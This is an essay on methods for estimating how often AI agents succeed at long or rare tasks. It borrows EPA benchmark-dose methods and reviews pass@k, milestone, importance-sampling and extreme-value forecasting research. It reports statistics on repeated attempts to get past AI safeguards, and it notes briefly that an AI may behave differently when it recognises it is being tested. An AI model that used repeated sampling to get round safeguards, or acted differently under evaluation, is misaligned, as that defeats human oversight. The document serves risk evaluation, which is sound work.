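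The estimated benchmark dose has sampling error, so regulators use the lower limit of its one-sided 95% confidence interval. At that lower dose, they can be fairly confident that the extra risk is no more than 10%, provided the fitted curve is right. For AI agents, the equivalent is the upper confidence limit on the 10% horizon.

The older method was to find the highest tested dose at which the animals did not respond significantly more often than the controls, and treat it as harmless. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so it makes a chemical look safer under this method. EPA cites simulations and reanalyses in which doses that passed this test raised the response by 5 to 20% on average.

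Reporting that an agent solved none of the longest tasks is the older method. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed all 13 of Google DeepMind's simulated whole attacks, but its success rate on challenges of that kind could still be as high as about 21%. With this method, a developer could get a reassuring result by running fewer tests. With a benchmark dose, a better experiment narrows the interval and so raises the permitted dose. Similarly, testing an agent on more long tasks would usually lower the upper limit on its 10% horizon.

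EPA recommends always reporting the dose that produces 10% extra risk, so that people can compare chemicals. It uses 10% because most cancer experiments can't detect much less. For setting limits, the right level depends on how small a risk the data can measure, so EPA does not treat 10% as the default. Studies of developing offspring can often support 5%, and large studies of people can often support 1%.

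### Choosing among the curves

EPA works through an example with four groups of 45 to 50 animals. One animal responded in the undosed group, and 6, 15 and 20 responded at doses of 8, 21 and 60 units. The assessor fits several curves, discards any that fit poorly, and calculates the benchmark dose and its lower limit from each of the others. Two of the seven curves failed the test of fit, and three of the rest turned out to be identical for these data, which left three different answers:

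| Curve | AIC (lower is better) | Dose for 10% extra risk | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 173.6 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Weibull (toxicological) | 174.9 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Probit | 175.3 | 6.4 | 1.7 |

The benchmark doses are within a factor of 1.5 of each other, but the limits differ by a factor of four. If the limits were close together, EPA would use the curve with the best AIC. Since they aren't, EPA prefers the lowest limit, 1.7, even though that limit comes from the curve with the worst AIC of the three. EPA calls its criteria at this stage "necessarily somewhat arbitrary".

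EPA also lets assessors drop the highest dose when no curve fits well, because results at very high doses add little information about the response near 10% but can strongly affect the curve there. In another of its examples, dropping the highest dose moved the lower limit from 46 to 62 units. The equivalent for AI is to leave out the shortest tasks, where a few lapses can flatten the whole curve. It would be sensible to apply EPA's conditions here too, by leaving out these tasks only when the fit is poor and publishing the results with and without them.

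European food regulators now prefer to average over the curves with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about each curve. They also report the ratio of the benchmark dose's upper limit to its lower limit as a measure of uncertainty. The equivalent ratio for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, is about 12.

A prior can partly make up for a small experiment. In one case study in *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (2026), bootstrap intervals from a small, poorly designed experiment depended heavily on the number of resamples, while the Bayesian intervals were stable. In another, a prior built from several earlier studies improved the estimates. Evaluators could build a prior from the slopes of older agents' curves, but if new agents' curves have a different shape, the resulting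 interval would be wrong despite being stable.

### Below the point of departure

The limit the assessor chooses becomes the *point of departure*, where any extrapolation begins. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) define it as a dose near the lower end of the observed range, which the assessor can estimate without much extrapolation. How the assessor extrapolates below that dose depends on how the chemical causes cancer.

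If the mechanism suggests low-dose linearity, or nobody knows enough about the mechanism, EPA draws a straight line from the point of departure down to zero extra risk. Starting from a 10% response, the line is

extra risk = 10% × dose / point of departure

If there is good evidence that the response is not linear at low doses, the assessor can instead divide the point of departure by *uncertainty factors*, each often 10. These account for differences between animals and people, differences among people, and gaps in the data. The result is a dose that is probably safe, but this method doesn't estimate the risk at that dose or any other.

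To compare the two methods, suppose the factors multiply to 1,000. On the straight line, a dose 1,000 times below the 10% point has an extra risk of one in 10,000. Someone who believes that a no-effect dose exists would expect no extra risk at that dose.

The straight line removes most of the disagreement between curves. In the benzophenone data, three curves gave doses for a one-in-a-million risk that differed by a factor of more than 3,000. Lines drawn from the same curves' 10% doses gave doses of 0.000077, 0.000070 and 0.000051 units for that risk, which differ by a factor of only 1.5. These doses are about as strict as the strictest curve's and far stricter than those of the other two. As EPA notes, such a line is an upper bound on the risk when the true curve lies below it.

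### The same rule for an AI agent

The three curves for the agent with a two-hour 50% horizon match at 50% and 80% success, and their 10% horizons are still fairly similar, at 12.8, 11.6 and 5.5 times the 50% horizon. Since a long task is a low dose, the straight line is

success rate = 10% × (10% horizon) / (task time)

The table compares each curve with a line drawn from its central estimate of the 10% horizon:

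| Curve | 10% horizon | Success on a 60-hour task: curve | Line | 1% horizon: curve | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 26 hours | 5.1% | 4.3% | 415 hours | 256 hours |
| Probit | 23 hours | 3.8% | 3.9% | 171 hours | 232 hours |
| Weibull (survival) | 11 hours | 0.05% | 1.8% | 29 hours | 110 hours |

On the 60-hour task, the curves disagree by a factor of about 100 and the lines by a factor of 2.3.

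This agreement is not evidence that the lines are right, because any shared rule would bring the three estimates closer together, and a shallower line would bring them closer still. If the Weibull curve is correct, the line from its 10% horizon overstates the success rate on the 60-hour task by a factor of 37. Regulators accept overestimates because they want a limit that is probably safe. The more serious problem is in the first row, where the line is below the logistic curve and would therefore understate the success rate if that curve is correct.

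### Why the line is not cautious

On the straight line, the success rate halves each time the task length doubles. The logistic curve in the example has a slope β of 0.86, so each doubling in its low tail multiplies the success rate by 0.55. The line therefore falls proportionally further below the curve as tasks get longer. It gives 0.62% where the curve gives 1%, and 0.04% where the curve gives 0.1%. The same happens for every logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less.

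Most of the slopes fitted to recent AIs are in that range. Zhao estimated a slope above 1 for only one of 20 AIs in the data from METR's January 2026 suite. In the older data the figure was 15 of 32, so the line would have looked much safer to an evaluator who had checked it against those. Here is how the line performs for five of the leading AIs in the newer data:

| AI | Slope β | Success rate on the line where the fitted curve gives 1% |
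|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.01 | 0.92% |
| o3 | 0.90 | 0.70% |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.19% |

If the logistic curve is right, the line is too low by a factor of five for Claude Opus 4.6. This error is small compared with the disagreement between curves, but it understates the risk.

The true slopes may be steeper than these, because lapses and errors in task times both flatten a fitted curve. METR's correction for errors in task times raises the slope for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 0.6 to about 0.77. Even with a steeper slope, the line would not be an upper bound.

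Toxicologists run into this problem less often, partly because they usually rule it out beforehand. EPA advises assessors to consider keeping the equivalent exponents at 1 or more, and its software does so by default. A smaller exponent makes the curve extremely steep near zero dose, which can make the lower limit on the benchmark dose very small. In the example with four groups of animals, the best logistic and Weibull fits both had an exponent of exactly 1, the lowest allowed. However, EPA suggests trying unconstrained curves when the data seem to call for them.

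An evaluator who copied the default would hide the problem. For the two-hour agent, fixing the slope at 1 and keeping the same 50% horizon would cut the 1% horizon from 415 to 198 hours. There is also no good reason to impose the constraint on AI agents. For an agent, steepness near zero dose means only that the success rate falls slowly as tasks become extremely long, which is quite possible if a few of those tasks are easy for it.

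The straight line has little justification here, because the argument for low-dose linearity in cancer doesn't apply to task length. The "dose" 1/t is only a convenient way to make the formulas match, and a line that is straight when plotted against 1/t would be curved if the dose were defined as 1/√t instead.

### When the 10% point is out of reach

For the strongest agents, even the 10% horizon can be far beyond the data. METR's published fits for Claude Opus 4.6 imply 10% horizons of about 480 hours with the AI's own slope, 115 hours with a slope shared by all AIs, and 125 hours with the Weibull curve. The longest task in the suite took 30 hours, so all three estimates require too much extrapolation to qualify as a point of departure.

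Toxicologists have the same difficulty when even the lowest dose affects many of the animals. The benchmark dose could then be just below that dose or orders of magnitude lower, and EPA warns that the quality of the fit doesn't help determine which. EPA considers testing lower doses the best solution.

Starting the line at a higher success rate is a poor substitute. METR's own-slope curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of about 37% at 30 hours. A straight line from there reaches 1% at 1,100 hours, while the curve reaches 1% at 27,000 hours. The curve's figure may be far too high, but drawing the line doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

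### What evaluators could adopt

The most useful part of the method is reporting the horizon at the lowest success rate the data can support. For an agent whose 10% horizon is within the range of tested tasks, the evaluator would publish that horizon, its upper 95% limit, and the number of tasks and passes near it. For stronger agents, the evaluator might have to stop at the 30% or 50% horizon and say so.

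Suppose the two-hour agent has the same errors as before, a factor of two in the 50% horizon and 10% in the slope, with a correlation of −0.5. The upper limit on its 10% horizon is then about 61 hours, compared with a central estimate of 26. A straight line starting at 61 hours stays above the central logistic curve until tasks reach about 6,500 hours, so starting from the upper limit hides the line's error up to that length. But the gap between 26 and 61 hours was meant to cover sampling error. If the true 10% horizon is 61 hours, sampling error uses up the whole gap, and the line's wrong slope is not covered.

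A better default would use a shallower line:

success rate = 10% × (10% horizon / task time)^0.6

The exponent 0.6 is just below the lowest of the ten slopes that Zhao gives for leading AIs. It would need regular review, because the three AIs with the longest 50% horizons also have the three shallowest slopes. If this trend is real rather than a result of lapses and noisy task times, 0.6 could soon be too steep.

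Evaluators could also use explicit margins, like uncertainty factors. For example, a developer might multiply the 61-hour limit by 4, because experts' guesses of task length are often wrong by a factor of that size, and by 2 in case an attacker has better tools than the evaluator. The developer would then apply safeguards for any hazardous task shorter than the result, about 490 hours, without estimating the chance of success. Separate margins let critics dispute each number individually and let the developer reduce a margin by collecting better evidence. However, too many margins would make almost every task count as within reach.

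### A policy choice that looks like an estimate

The obvious objection to any default is that it is a policy choice presented as an estimate. Take the two-hour agent, a hazardous task of 400 hours, and a regulator who tolerates a success rate of at most 2%. Four reasonable rules give these results:

| Starting point | Exponent | Success rate on a 400-hour task | Under the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
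| Central estimate, 26 hours | 1 | 0.6% | Yes |
| Upper limit, 61 hours | 1 | 1.5% | Yes |
| Central estimate, 26 hours | 0.6 | 1.9% | Yes |
| Upper limit, 61 hours | 0.6 | 3.2% | No |

No test result changes between the rows, so the choice of rule alone decides whether the agent passes.

The objection is correct, and EPA more or less concedes it by calling its cancer guidelines a "non-binding statement of policy". But extending a fitted curve also involves a policy choice. On the 400-hour task, the logistic curve gives 1.0%, the probit 0.3%, and the Weibull practically zero, so an analyst who reports just one of them has made such a choice, probably without noticing. A default at least applies the same rule to every developer, and a regulator can set it before anyone knows the scores.

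A default also determines who has to produce evidence. EPA uses the straight line when too little is known about the mechanism, so a company that wants a different extrapolation needs evidence of how its chemical works. An AI regulator could likewise assume a shallow tail unless the developer shows why success should disappear faster, for example by showing that every run fails because the agent lacks the same skill. Developers know their agents best and can run the most tests, so it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on them.

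Writing that "the agent has a 3.2% chance of success" would be misleading, because the figure combines a confidence limit with a deliberately cautious exponent. A report could instead state that the default rule gives 3.2%, that the fitted curves range from about zero to 1.0%, and that no one has tested the agent on a task longer than the longest in the suite. EPA's guidelines for chemicals similarly allow an assessment to present results from several approaches when each has significant biological support and scientists have not agreed on one.

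## Measuring rare success directly

An evaluator who has a suitable long task can estimate an agent's success rate at it without a curve or a default rule, by running the agent on the task many times and counting the passes. The difficulty is the number of runs this takes, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce it.

### How many failures are enough

After n failed runs, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is the value at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of n failures, equals 5%:

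upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is very close to 3/n.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An agent that fails eight runs out of eight could still have a success rate of almost one in three. If one of the runs succeeds, the evaluator needs 473 runs instead of 299 to show that the rate is below 1%.

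An agent with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing this test by succeeding at least once in 299 runs. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance what to do after a success, because adding runs until the bound is low enough invalidates the claim of 95% confidence.

The bound also applies only to the exact task and prompt used. An evaluator who wants the average success rate over a class of tasks learns very little from repeating one of them. If runs at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 299 runs at one task give about as much information about the average as one run at each of two different tasks. Running 299 different tasks once each would give a far better estimate of the average, but the evaluator would learn almost nothing about whether a success can be repeated.

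### Estimating pass@k

When some runs succeed, the evaluator can estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. It is tempting to put the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that this consistently gives too low an answer. Pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens, so underestimating p does more damage than overestimating it by the same amount. The paper's unbiased estimator, which is right on average, avoids the problem. If c of n runs passed, it is

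pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no pass. With 2 passes in 20 runs, the formula gives 76% for pass@10, while plugging the observed 10% pass rate into 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives 65%.

The formula works only when k is no larger than n, and it is very noisy near that limit. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate at k = n is always either 0 or 100%. For a task with a 1% success rate, 63% of 100-run evaluations give a pass@100 estimate of 100%, and the rest give 0. These estimates average to the true value of 63%, but no single estimate is close to it. The formula is much more useful for averaging over many tasks.

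### Why the last tasks take so long

On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over many tasks often shrinks much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined AIs' attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and attempts to get past AIs' safeguards with 159 harmful prompts. The chance of repeated failure fell exponentially for each problem or prompt, but the average usually followed a power law, roughly k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts.

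The explanation is that after k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks are those with success rates below about 1/k. The average therefore depends on how many tasks have such tiny rates. Suppose that near zero, the density of tasks with success rate p is A × p^(b−1), where A is a constant. Since (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) for small p,

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) × A p^(b−1) dp = A × Γ(b) / k^b

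where Γ(b) is the gamma function, a fixed number for a given b. If b = 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. If b = 0.3, so that more tasks cluster near zero, ten times as many attempts only halve the number. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of clustering. One AI in their data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Every prompt got past its safeguards within the available attempts, so there was no cluster of very low rates.

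A power law means that an attacker with many possible targets keeps gaining from extra attempts long after the easy targets are gone. But *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the share of tasks solved levels off at the share with a success rate above zero. Evaluators cannot easily measure that ceiling, because after 10,000 failures an impossible task looks the same as one with a success rate of one in a million.

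### Predicting more attempts than anyone has made

An evaluator may have ten runs per task and want to know how often a model would succeed at least once in a thousand. Kazdan and colleagues predict this by assuming that per-task success rates follow a beta distribution. They fit the distribution to the number of passes on each task, then calculate the average pass@k it implies.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on coding, mathematics and safeguard-evasion problems, with 10,000 attempts available for each problem. Using roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than earlier methods did. The most common earlier method, which draws a straight line on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They could not test predictions involving success rates below about one in 10,000. They also assumed that every attempt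 starts afresh, whereas a real attacker may learn from failures.

Such a prediction depends heavily on the assumed beta distribution. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that, apart from special cases, n runs per task determine average pass@k only up to k = n, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

For example, suppose two agents both succeed 1% of the time on average. The first has success rates spread evenly across tasks between 0 and 2%. The second has a rate of about 0.42% on half the tasks and 1.58% on the other half. With three runs per task, both agents have exactly the same chances of passing a task zero, one, two or three times, so no number of tasks can distinguish them. After 1,000 attempts per task, though, the first would leave about 5% of tasks unsolved and the second only 0.7%.

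Singh and Singh measured how much this matters in some of the same 10,000-attempt data. They imagined an evaluator with unlimited tasks but only 16 runs at each. The share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 runs per task, the estimate became almost exact in one case, a set of school mathematics problems in which the AI solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time. The beta method understated the remaining failures on that set by a factor of at least 85, because the shape it assumes can't represent a single problem so much harder than the rest.

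More tasks make the average more precise, but it takes more runs per task to show how much repeated attempts help. To learn how much a thousand attempts help, an evaluator has to make close to a thousand attempts at some tasks or state the assumption used to extrapolate from fewer.

### Multiplying the stages

Complete runs are an inefficient way to study a rare success because most of them fail early and reveal nothing about the later stages. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *milestone method*, which tests the stages separately:

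1. Divide the task into stages that the agent has to pass in order.
2. For each stage, start the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones.
3. Run it several times from there and record how often it passes.
4. Multiply the pass rates.

If a task has five stages, each with a 40% pass rate, the overall success rate is 0.4^5, or about 1%. With 100 attempts at each stage, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 27% of its value. If the stages are equally long, this takes as much work as 100 complete runs. Reaching the same precision with complete runs would take about 1,300 of them.

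Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each stage, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the agent passed every stage in the prescribed order, the method's intervals contained the measured rate for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted every run with a correct final answer, the intervals missed the measured rate for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

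The agents had found other ways to the answer. Højmark and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks whose steps depend on each other, and they expect the bias to be worse for more open-ended work, such as fixing several faults in a large program in any order. An attacker also need not follow the evaluator's stages. The method can err in the other direction too, and the two errors may not cancel. Zhao's arithmetic experiments suggest that an agent may do better at a stage when it starts fresh than when it gets there after a long run.

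### When every stage fails

Agents sometimes fail every attempt at every stage. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two early Gemini AIs each failed all ten attempts at each of the four stages. Ten failed attempts at the complete task would have put the upper bound on the chance of success at about 31%, with 97.5% confidence. By combining the results from the four stages, Phuong and colleagues put the upper bound on the chance of success in one complete attempt below one in 2,700.

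Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what the same forty failures imply about an attacker who keeps trying. The answer depends on how much progress each failure destroys. Let p be the pass rate at each of k stages and B the number of stage attempts the attacker can make. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is about

- B × p^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start
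- (B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps every stage it has completed.

An agent that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. From the Gemini results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could show with 97.5% confidence that an agent that loses its progress has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 stage attempts, or 185 by a more exact calculation. For an agent that keeps its progress, they could show this for only 10 attempts.

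An attacker often keeps stolen passwords, working code and a foothold on a network after a failed attempt, so the second case may be closer to many real attacks. In situations between the two cases, testing a stage that the attacker can pass easily and doesn't have to repeat adds little. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that the evaluator should concentrate on the stretches that remain hard to complete within the attacker's budget.

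Even the cautious figure of 10 depends on a strong assumption, that the pass rates measured from prepared starting points are upper limits on the agent's chances at every moment of a real attack, whatever has happened before. The assumption fails if, for example, 5% of attackers have a setup that makes two stages easy, while the others always fail both. Each stage then has a 5% pass rate, and multiplying the two rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both, when the real chance is 5%.

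### An expert who picks the next step

For stages the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues had a second method, called *expert best-of-N*. At each step, the AI proposes N possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them from most to least probable according to the AI itself. A human expert goes down the list and chooses the first one that would make progress. If the expert chooses the action in position i, the estimated success rate is multiplied by

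1 / (i × (i + 1))

If an expert takes the first action twice and then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%. The idea is that an agent that needs a lot of help would rarely succeed without it.

The method halves its estimate at each step, even when the agent's first proposed action is perfect. An agent that needs no help on a ten-step task and would succeed every time therefore gets an estimated success rate of 1/2^10, or about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low for all of their tasks and had little relation to the measured rates. The procedure also requires an expert to read several proposals at every step, which takes a lot of time on a long task. It may still be useful as a demonstration, since an expert can guide an agent to a success it would almost never reach unaided, but the resulting number should not inform a safety decision.

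### Making the rare event common

Højmark and colleagues traced the error to the weights. Expert best-of-N resembles *importance sampling*, a standard technique that makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The correct weight for each result is its probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. If the alteration makes an output 100 times more likely, each occurrence gets a weight of one hundredth.

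In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often AIs answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. They sampled answers from a version of each AI altered to be less cautious, then reweighted the answers to match the original. Their estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

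Their brute-force sampling also found harmful answers that single tries missed. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Innocuous changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is a reason to spread runs over several versions of a prompt.

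Long agent tasks are much harder to reweight. The weight for a whole run is a product of ratios, one for each word or fragment the AI writes. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by about 5%, independently of the others, the weights typically vary by a factor of about three over 500 fragments and by a factor of several million over 100,000. In the longer case, a handful of runs would dominate the estimate. Another difficulty is that reducing an AI's caution makes it willing to answer more often, but does not give it the ability to finish a project it cannot do.

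### Forecasting from the highest rates

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle a slightly different problem. A developer tests an AI on a thousand queries, but users will send it millions, and some of those will be much more likely to draw out dangerous behaviour than anything in the test. The method forecasts how bad the worst query will be:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the AI shows the behaviour.
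2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. It predicts that the largest values in a sample follow one of a few standard patterns, almost regardless of the distribution they come from.

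In an invented example, one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line it shrinks by another third for each further factor of ten, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The forecast therefore shows a risk in a large deployment even though all the test queries looked safe.

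Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, presumably because ordinary queries are a poor guide to extreme ones.

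The forecast uses only ten data points and assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the AI's answers breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations up to a factor of about a thousand.

In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one specified sentence from the AI's own word probabilities, without sampling any answers. Evaluators can't do this for a task in which an agent uses tools, reacts to the results and can succeed in countless ways, so they would have to run every task repeatedly. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues did estimate probabilities by repeated sampling, taking at least 100 answers per query, and the forecasts were still accurate. For agents, running 1,000 long tasks 100 times each would cost £6.5 million at the £65 per attempt that AISI reported for its simulated network attack.

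If somebody did this, the forecast would describe the easiest target in a larger collection of similar ones, which is what an attacker who can choose among many targets wants to know. It would not predict success on tasks longer than those in the sample.

Newer work extends the method. Angell and colleagues feed their less compute-intensive estimates into extreme-value forecasts, and report that these accurately predict average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting formula but trains the AI so that its highest risk scores are easier to forecast. A developer using this approach would need fresh test queries to check that the training had not just moved the rare failures to other queries.

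### Where to put the runs

An evaluator with a limited budget must choose which tasks to run. Engineers who test explosives face the same choice when they want to find the shock level that sets off a detonator 99.9% of the time, because every test uses up a detonator. A traditional procedure reduces the shock after each detonation and increases it after each failure. This keeps the trials near the median, so they estimate the median well but extremes poorly.

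Simulations with 20 to 50 trials have compared other designs. Designs that estimated the whole curve and calculated the extreme from it were more accurate than designs that targeted the extreme directly when the assumed curve was right, but they lost more accuracy when it was wrong.

The same trade-off appears for the two-hour agent. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate its 1% success rate on 415-hour tasks to within a factor of 1.8 either way, with 95% confidence, and uses a different task for every run. If the success curve is exactly logistic, three designs compare as follows:

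| Success rates at the chosen tasks | Task lengths | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 73% and 27% | 38 minutes and 6.4 hours | about 1,190 |
| 92% and 8% | 7 minutes and 33 hours | about 530 |
| 1% | 415 hours | about 1,120 |

Moving away from the median more than halves the number of runs needed. In the best design, about three quarters of the runs go to the 33-hour tasks.

Only the last design would still work if the curve were not logistic. The other two would give almost the same answer whether or not success disappears after 100 hours, and lapses on the 7-minute tasks would badly distort the second design's estimate. Since the shape of the curve is the main uncertainty, the evaluator should put most of the runs on the longest tasks available, even if a textbook design would include many easy ones. For this agent, even 60-hour tasks would help a lot, because the logistic and Weibull curves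 differ by a factor of 100 at that length.

For a fixed set of tasks, Kazdan and colleagues give each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. Their formula for the ideal allocation gives the most runs to tasks with a success rate near 1/(2k), which is 0.5% for pass@100. A task that the agent solves one time in five needs hardly any more runs, because the agent would almost certainly solve it within 100 attempts. The evaluator must then analyse the results task by task, since a simple average over all runs would give the hard tasks too much weight and make the agent look weaker than it is.

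### The price of a success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report cost alongside success rates. If each attempt has the same cost and the same chance of success, the expected cost of one success is

cost per attempt / success rate

At £65 per attempt and a 1% success rate, each success costs the attacker £6,500 on average. An AI that succeeds only 0.2% of the time but costs £5 per attempt is cheaper, at £2,500 per success.

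An attacker with a success rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed, and an evaluator needs about 3/p failures without a success to rule out that rate. Testing one task this thoroughly therefore costs about three times what a successful attacker would expect to spend, or £19,400 in the first example. A large developer can easily afford that for one task, but not for every target an attacker might choose.

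Suitable tasks are scarce even when evaluators have enough money, because they cannot let an agent attack a working hospital or grow a dangerous pathogen. They instead use simulated networks, harmless substitutes and isolated stages of a task, each of which can change the success rate. AISI's networks had no active defenders, which makes an attack easier, while a substitute may lack a shortcut that exists in the real world. An AI may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

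Direct measurement does avoid the large expense of timing humans on every task, which fitting a success curve requires. But someone who only wants to know whether an agent can do one particular task still needs proof that the task can be done, because 299 failures at a broken task are not evidence about the agent's ability. The most convincing proof is for an expert to complete the task, even if that takes 400 hours.
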